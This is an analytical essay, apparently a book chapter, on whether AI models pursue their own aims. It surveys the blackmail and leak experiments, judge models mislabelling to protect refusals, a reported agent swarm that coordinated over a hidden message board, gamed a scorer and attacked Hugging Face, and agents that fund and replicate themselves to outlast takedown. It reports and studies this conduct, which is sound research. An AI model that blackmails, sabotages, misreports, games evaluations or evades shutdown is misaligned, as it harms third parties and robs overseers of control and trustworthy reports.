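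A prompt's wording can hide consistency as well as create it. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. With the original prompt, GPT-4o seemed less willing to make the sacrifice than OpenAI's reasoning models. With a prompt rewritten to avoid confusing framing and memorised answers, all four models tested overwhelmingly chose the sacrifice. People's answers change with framing too, so sensitivity to wording does not prove that a model has no aims, but it does mean that one prompt is never enough to establish an aim.

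### Whether models work for what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether inferred preferences affect what models do. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting.

They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promise.

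If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have written better entries for the outcomes they preferred. Those entries won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time. Entries by models told they were "world-class" writers rather than "skilled" ones won 61.2 per cent of the time, so the role assigned in the prompt mattered more than the models' stated preferences.

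There are two reasons for caution. First, when the promised outcome was plainly harmful, the entries got worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no promise attached. The models were therefore not indifferent to consequences, though Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained them to avoid. Second, training may have taught models to work equally well whatever their preferences, as a conscientious translator does for clients she likes and clients she dislikes. The experiment would then miss preferences that affect other kinds of decision. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model will work for the things it ranks highly in a questionnaire.

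### The blackmail experiment

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested behavioural aims more directly, by giving 16 models from several developers the chance to do harm in a simulated company. Each model played "Alex", which handled the company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, Alex learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that afternoon. Alex could use the affair to threaten Kyle, though nobody had asked it to. In another scenario, Alex could leak a military contractor's confidential documents to a competitor.

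Anthropic varied whether the model faced replacement and whether it had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. In the versions with a conflict, the prompt told Alex to serve American interests, and the company then adopted a more global outlook. Otherwise, the prompt gave Alex no goal, and any replacement would have the same priorities. The table shows how often each model did harm in 100 attempts.

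| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
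| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none of them blackmailed anyone, and there was only one leak. The models therefore had no general inclination to blackmail, and something in the situation gave them a reason to do it.

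The model's reason for leaking mostly came from the prompt. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and it leaked documents under every one. The rate ranged from 84 per cent for a goal about individual autonomy to 2 per cent for one about putting ethical principles first. A model that leaks for either of two opposite goals is probably pursuing whichever one it was given. GPT-4.1's blackmail looks similar, since the rate fell from 80 per cent to zero when the model had no assigned goal.

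Claude Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it still blackmailed Kyle in 86 per cent of runs when it had no assigned goal and its successor would share its priorities. This is the experiment's best evidence for a stable aim of self-preservation. However, a test by Wyatt Walls, quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, suggests that the self-preservation depended on one line of the prompt about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Anthropic could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire to survive, how much from a mistaken belief that the company needed the model, and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

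Instructions not to do harm were only partly effective. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent and its leaking rate from 96 to 75 per cent. An aim that persists despite a direct prohibition looks more like the model's own, but the prompt still included an instruction to serve American interests, so the model may have been handling a conflict between two instructions badly.

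The scenario also resembles a thriller, so the models may have been playing the part of a threatened computer. Anthropic deliberately closed off the harmless options, and concedes that placing the affair so close to the threat may have encouraged the models to use it. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they treat the scenario as fiction. But a model can play a role without stating that it is doing so, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

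### What changed in 2026

The Next Web (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed Kyle in the evaluation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how Anthropic achieved this and why they think the earlier models misbehaved.

The researchers' explanation is that the models were playing a role learned in training. Anthropic had trained its earlier models for safety mostly in ordinary chats. When a model had to act through email and other tools, it fell back on what its original training text had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The model was the same each time, so the name must have made the difference, but it isn't the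 whole explanation because the model also misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The drop fits the role explanation, but it is weaker evidence for it than the effect of the name, because training can change a model's aims as well as its roles.

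A score of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached nearly zero after training on scenarios much like the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. When researchers suppressed the internal signs that Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that result along with new experiments on current models from six developers.

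One of these experiments comes close to Kenton's test. Developers often use one model to grade another's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to help with either mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judges only had to say whether it had complied, so the correct answer was always no.

The researchers then changed the label's stated effect but kept the records and the correct answers the same. When "non-compliant" labels would train future models to stop refusing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the effect, so that a truthful label would no longer train away the refusals, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. With no stated effect, it was 27.8 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the reversal reduced wrong labels from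 74.4 to 3.3 per cent.

These judges were acting as agents by Kenton's definition, and they favoured an outcome in which future models kept refusing. The prompt described what their labels would do but did not include an instruction to protect refusals, so that aim did not come from their instructions. Pursuing it also meant doing their assigned job badly. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time, even when it could decline to answer.

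It is less clear that nobody gave them this aim. Anthropic trains Claude to object to certain kinds of harm, so the judges may have been staying in character and taking the character's values further than Anthropic wanted. Judges from other developers were much less affected. In the first version, 11.1 per cent of GPT-5.5's labels were wrong, and 1.1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But Lynch and colleagues had picked refusals of a kind that Claude models care about, and did not look as hard for what might lead the other models to mislabel.

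Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7 per cent when the prompt made clear that any refusal, even an ethical one, counted as non-compliance. In most of the remaining cases it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to judge. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2 per cent of the time. A firm instruction was therefore enough to override the aim in Opus 4.8, while in Mythos Preview it mostly replaced dishonest answers with open objections.

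The other experiments give less support to the idea that models have stable aims. In 19 of 20 runs in a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission with an experiment it objected to, and it hid this from its colleagues in 11 of them. But the scenario had supplied the objection through records of what Gemini had supposedly said before. In a scenario about a failing start-up, GPT-5.5 altered records to protect a dishonest founder in 13 of 20 runs, but in some runs it warned his investors against his wishes. It is hard to find one stable aim that explains both actions.

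In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues, however, cite a public case. After a volunteer rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted to a software project, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This incident cannot show whether the agent had a stable aim, because nobody reran it with a different prompt.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

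These studies mostly changed one thing at a time. Anthropic changed the model's goal, Kutasov and colleagues changed its name, and Lynch and colleagues changed the effect of its actions. A better test would vary all three in the same task. The labelling experiment is a good starting point because it has a correct answer and the model has to give up accuracy to influence future training.

| Change to the labelling task | If the aim is stable | If the aim comes from the prompt | If the aim belongs to a learned role |
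|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse what the label does | Wrong labels fall | Wrong labels fall only if the prompt's goal concerns future models | Wrong labels fall if the character cares about refusals |
| Tell the model to make future models obedient | It still protects refusals | It works against refusals | It does what the character would do with that order |
| Give the model another name and character | It still protects refusals | No change while the goal stays the same | Its labels change with the character |

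The last change, to the character the model plays, is the most useful for telling a stable aim from a role. Suppose 75 per cent of a model's labels are wrong when it plays Claude. If the figure is about the same when it plays a ship's computer with no interest in ethics, the aim does not depend on the Claude character. If the figure falls to 5 per cent, the aim probably does depend on it. Researchers would need to try many characters, because a model's own habits can carry over into the characters it plays. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters from books and scripts, then removed the character at each decision to see what the model would have done anyway. The model's default already suited the character in three out of four choices. Where the two differed, the default was more cautious.

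A model with a stable aim might also hide it by playing whatever character it is given. Behaviour alone may not reveal this, so researchers would want to check whether the same goal appears inside the model with every character, perhaps using methods like those in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*.

The source of a model's aim affects what an owner should do when the model misbehaves. If the aim comes from the prompt, rewriting the prompt may be enough. If it belongs to a role, the developer has to change the role or train the model to keep to a better one in unfamiliar settings. If the aim is stable, neither remedy is reliable, and the owner has to limit what the model can access. The same limits are needed if the model plays the role in every conversation, until someone retrains the model.

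## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. It had given each agent a separate task and thought it had isolated them from one another. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face or to work together. Experiments on single models leave it uncertain whether an AI system has aims of its own, and this case raises the same question about a group of agents.

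OpenAI and a group of three outside researchers published separate investigations on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's findings, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a fuller chronology. OpenAI allowed the outside researchers to investigate; two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and why.

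### Who knew what, and when

The trouble began during training in May, when an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note asking for it in a shared service that agents used to install software. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Started the first message board | No sign that anyone noticed |
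| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service | An alert led staff to the board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Crashed the service with their traffic | Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and tests resumed |
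| 8–13 July | Built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July |
| 13–21 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI had an alert on the 19th, made the connection on the 20th and announced it on the 21st |

People at OpenAI saw part of this activity three times before the attack. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or why it mattered, so they fixed the security holes and let the tests restart. The company had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

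### From a request for help to an attack

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs have flaws that cannot be used this way, which they did not intend. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

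About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public. Both models ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure everything they could do.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were on the board and had sent over a thousand messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

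The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw, and they could have submitted it. But some had read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

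The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents targeted the company's systems to look for records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July one of them found a way in, and hundreds dropped other projects to join it. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during this period, and over 90 per cent of them took part. The agents obtained internal passwords, private code and some private data. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. According to OpenAI, the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores.

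### How the agents organised themselves

On 9 July a new agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself on the board. OpenAI had allowed it much more computing, so the founder sent it a file of findings and let it take over. The new agent then began to delegate, issuing about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled had at some point received work traceable to it. Its main projects were to swap the test programs for easier ones, alter the records of what agents had done, and interfere with the scoring. It could not force other agents to help, and others led the attack on Hugging Face. It sent some assignments for that attack, but seems to have stopped pursuing it when no agent found a connection to its own test.

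The agents also developed rules. They marked messages HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan, and a shared file could have an owner. In one case a file disappeared and its owner did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. The teammate looked for a precedent from another agent and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it put the copy in place, and the owner later thanked it.

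Cooperation often broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. A third complained that a peer was blocking a shared queue and ignoring requests to pause. Anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

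An agent could ruin its own test by running some of the experiments. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One volunteer promised to report back from an experiment and was never heard from again. Its peers warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Another agreed to an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer told it that its score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". It seems to have gone ahead, reasoning that "continuity and fairness says go".

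These sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many of the volunteers expected to fail whatever they did because they were "poisoned", the agents' word for having already seen the flag by improper means. Agents with more to lose could be more careful. One invented a device that would send the board information about the scoring after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, but it deleted its own copy minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

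A few agents declined to take part in the attack. One judged it malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes another that called it "clearly unethical". Others objected to particular methods. One agent wanted to send a dataset's owner a polite email asking for access, and asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and was apparently the one that had found the way into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed passwords.

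### How much the investigators could check

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Most were far too long for a person to read, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that these assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They may therefore have made the swarm look better coordinated or better intentioned than it was, and the researchers could not rule out that the assistants had lied.

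Agents had falsified some of the recorded output in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test. The researchers could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but claims about what the agents wanted are less so, because they rest on what the agents wrote and how another AI system classified it.

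OpenAI chose the dates under review, could remove anything non-public from the report, and did not let the researchers run the main model. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. They say they stand by their conclusions, but that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgement calls in drafting. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's account of that is the only one.

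### OpenAI's four causes

The first cause in that account is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model.

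The second cause is persistence. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and they were more likely to join the board when the task was harder or they had more room to reason.

The third cause OpenAI gives is unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of such communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which tried to reproduce the incident, offers some support for this explanation, though it calls the evidence crude. Agents asked other agents for help much more often when a line added to their instructions told them they had been trained to collaborate.

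The last cause is that agents adopted goals from their peers. One agent held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if someone had authorised it.

None of these causes requires a lasting wish to break into companies. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack outside systems in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so the aim probably came at least partly from the situation.

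### Whether cheating spreads from agent to agent

It is hard to tell from the incident how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so its peers may only have given it an excuse.

Vaid (2026) avoided this problem in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by controlling what each agent saw. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

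| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, none on this one | 70% |
| An empty record on both problems | 32% |
| Notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 39% |

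An agent that sees a teammate's cheat gets both working code and a sign that cheating is tolerated. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Approval therefore affects copying, but most agents still copied the cheat after learning that its author had been penalised.

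The effect was strong in larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In a separate experiment with teams, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning if the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label.

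These results support OpenAI's fourth cause and mean that testing an agent alone can be a poor guide to what it will do in a group. They are weaker evidence that groups acquire lasting aims. The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, and when the large networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of work.

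### Anthropic's incidents

Single agents have also attacked real companies. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 real systems. The model then used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

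Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

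Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no coordination between agents in any of the four incidents. The incidents show that a model can do serious damage to strangers while only trying to finish its assigned work. The assessment leaves out a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In that case, according to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs.

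### The swarm and the five questions

The swarm's boundary was loose. Any agent that could reach the board could join under any name, and some agents also used other channels. After 13 July, another set of agents found the board and adopted its practice of signing messages, but it is unclear whether they belonged to the same swarm. Individual agents were easier to tell apart, as the researchers' success in tracing messages shows.

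The agents depended on OpenAI for *resources*. They pooled their work and took over outside accounts and machines, but they still ran on OpenAI's computers with budgets OpenAI had set. Neither investigation reports that an agent found a way to pay for more computing.

The evidence on *continuance* is mixed. After OpenAI erased the first board, agents created another within days. The founder of the main new board did not know that others had started one about five hours earlier, which suggests a shared tendency of the model more than a surviving group. Some work outlasted the agents that began it. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained control of OpenAI's software service using material that earlier agents had left behind. But the attack on Hugging Face faded once its coordinators stopped. Nobody had ordered the swarm to stop before then, so its persistence is not evidence that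 it would have resisted such an order.

The agents showed a strong *response to sanctions*, though the sanction was imaginary. They expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they warned newcomers not to look at the flag and worked on ways to hide improper evidence. The threat changed how they cheated but did not make them stop. It also did not deter agents that thought they had already failed, which made poisoned agents easy to recruit.

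### Whose purposes the swarm served

The remaining question is about aims. Someone who had read only an agent's instructions might have predicted that it would cheat, but would have had no reason to expect it to wreck its own test for the benefit of strangers, or to hesitate over a shared file because of a rule other agents had made up. Someone who knew the board's projects and rules could have predicted both. By Dennett's rule, this favours treating the swarm as a temporary group agent in List and Pettit's sense. No agent's instructions mentioned breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the collective. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

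On the other reading, the swarm was pursuing only the goal OpenAI had assigned, which was to pass the test, but in a distorted way. Wijk and colleagues had their AI assistants classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
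| Solutions to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were labelled as mainly seeking the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, but other evidence supports them. The agents cooperated on methods of cheating that would have worked for all of them. They tried hard to deceive an automated scorer but showed little interest in deceiving people. Anderson notes that the swarm never moved on to anything more ambitious than its evaluation.

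The second reading better explains the swarm's goals, while the first explains its methods. Nearly every agent wanted a passing score, and most wanted it for an impossible task. The board's assignments, rules and shared discoveries turned that wish into a large attack that few, if any, of the agents could have carried out alone. Unlike the directors on Ana's board, most of the agents supported the group's decisions. The swarm's aim also depended on a mistake. If the agents had known that OpenAI would accept the flag however they got it, many would probably have submitted it on the first night.

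Researchers could test this by letting a similar swarm form in a sealed environment, waiting until it was working on the scorer, and then truthfully telling the agents that the flag was enough. If they submitted their answers and left, the score had been their purpose. If they went on gathering access for the collective, the group would have acquired an aim that no longer depended on the test. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on the main model because OpenAI has restricted access to it.

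OpenAI now rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which should help if the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only chasing a score. It is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. That would matter more if a group of agents can develop its own aims, because correcting the original task might then come too late.

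## Software that pays for itself and has no owner

OpenAI could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on its computers. Some developers are now experimenting with AI systems that hold their own money and that no single person can switch off. Courts already have a little experience with software that seems to have no owner. In 2022 an American regulator sued Ooki DAO, an organisation without an office or officers, for running an unregistered trading platform. The platform did not use AI, but the judge had to decide who or what was legally responsible for it.

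### How a regulator sued Ooki DAO

A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs a project through software and online votes. The software sits on a blockchain, a record that many independent computers maintain together, and people vote with digital tokens they can buy and sell.

Ooki DAO's software let people use borrowed money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. According to the *Order Instituting Proceedings* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner first ran it through an ordinary company, bZeroX. The company held "administrator keys", which let it rewrite the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds. It never registered with the CFTC and advertised its lack of identity checks as a benefit. In August 2021 the company handed the keys to the token holders, and the platform kept working as before.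 Kistner explained that when regulators asked for compliance, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and separately sued Ooki DAO. A lawsuit cannot go ahead until the plaintiff has served the defendant, which normally means delivering the papers to a person or an address. Ooki DAO had no address, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on its website and posted them in its discussion forum. Four cryptocurrency groups and investors objected. Some argued that a DAO is a technology and that suing one is like suing the internet.

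Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX over its use of the keys, so it could also sue the group that had taken them over. The DAO clearly knew about the lawsuit, since its members had discussed it in the forum and held a straw poll on how to respond. As a precaution, Orrick also made the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

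The law the CFTC was enforcing applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. In California, an unincorporated association is a group of people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, and who use a common name in circumstances where fairness requires a court to recognise the group. Orrick found that the token holders had joined together to govern the platform. On fairness, he reasoned that the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and that "someone must be responsible". Ooki DAO therefore counted as a person because it was made up of people, and Orrick did not treat the software itself as a person.

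The DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and to shut down its website. The order also bound the companies that hosted the site, according to a CFTC (2023) statement. *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) took the CFTC's factual claims as true because nobody had contested them, so it is a weaker precedent than a judgment after a full trial.

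### Who would have to pay

The CFTC held that anyone who had voted with their tokens was a member of the DAO and personally liable for its debts, as a business partner would be. Mersinger (2022), one of the CFTC's commissioners, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*. Mersinger imagined two token holders, one who votes on a single proposal unrelated to the violations and one who does not vote. Only the voter becomes liable for everything the DAO does wrong. The rule would even discourage people from voting to obey the law. Mersinger would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting the violations, a charge that depends on what they knew and did.

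Orrick thought that people who held tokens without voting probably belonged to the group too, but he doubted that the CFTC could make individual holders pay a penalty aimed at the DAO's treasury.

Private lawsuits may be more dangerous for token holders. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* reports that in March 2023 another federal court in California held that the same DAO might be a general partnership. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) describes a later case against a different organisation, in which a court let an investor pursue three investment firms as partners because they had allegedly helped to manage Lido DAO. People who run a business together without registering anything may not have the protection for their own property that Aron Salomon got by registering a company, though Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming have passed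 laws that limit liability for DAOs.

All these rulings depend on finding people who made decisions. If an AI system held the keys and nobody voted, a court would have to look for whoever had released it.

### Four levels of self-sovereignty

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the kind of system that would raise this problem. A self-sovereign agent is a lasting AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts online without continuing human involvement. It works without ongoing supervision (operational independence), funds itself without a fixed sponsor (resource autonomy), can move or copy itself between computers so that no single party can easily shut it down (persistence), and changes its methods when its surroundings change (adaptive capability).

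Qu and colleagues expect agents to acquire these properties in stages.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its passwords |
| 2. Self-sustaining | Hold money and earn at least what it spends | The host shuts down the machine or account it depends on, whatever its bank balance |
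| 3. Persistent | Start copies of itself on other machines | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own strategies and code to get round obstacles | Hosts must keep finding new ways to remove it |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue, E[R], at least equals its operating cost over some period:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(hosting) + C(transactions) + C(failed runs).

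Suppose an agent designs posters and sells ten a day for $6 each. Each attempt at a poster costs $2 to run the model and $1 for outside tools. The agent also pays $8 a day for its server and $2 a day in payment fees.

| Per day | Every attempt succeeds | Half the attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 | $60 |
| Model, successful attempts | $20 | $20 |
| Tools, successful attempts | $10 | $10 |
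| Hosting | $8 | $8 |
| Transactions | $2 | $2 |
| Failed attempts | $0 | $30 |
| Surplus | $20 | −$10 |

If half the attempts fail, the agent needs twenty attempts to sell ten posters, and the cost of the failed ones turns its profit into a loss. It breaks even when 60 per cent succeed. An agent that breaks even on average over a year can still run out of money in a bad week if it has no savings.

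Software reaches level 3 when new copies appear faster than anyone removes old ones, which Qu and colleagues write as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown). If each copy starts another every ten days on average and hosts remove 8 per cent of the copies each day, the population grows by about 2 per cent a day and doubles in five weeks. If hosts remove 12 per cent a day instead, the population shrinks by about 2 per cent a day and eventually dies out, even if nobody ever knows where all the copies are.

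Even at the lower removal rate, the line of an agent that starts as a single copy dies out four times in five if removals are random, because hosts often remove the first few copies before they multiply. Defenders therefore gain a lot by acting early. They can also stop an agent from reaching the second threshold by keeping it below the first, since an agent without a surplus cannot pay for copies.

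### Independence through infrastructure

An agent may also be hard to stop because of where it runs. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) argue that an AI system can gain independence by running on infrastructure that no single party can switch off. They call this sovereignty, in a much narrower sense than a state's. An agent qualifies if nobody can end it by acting alone, even if it has no right to rule and no power over others.

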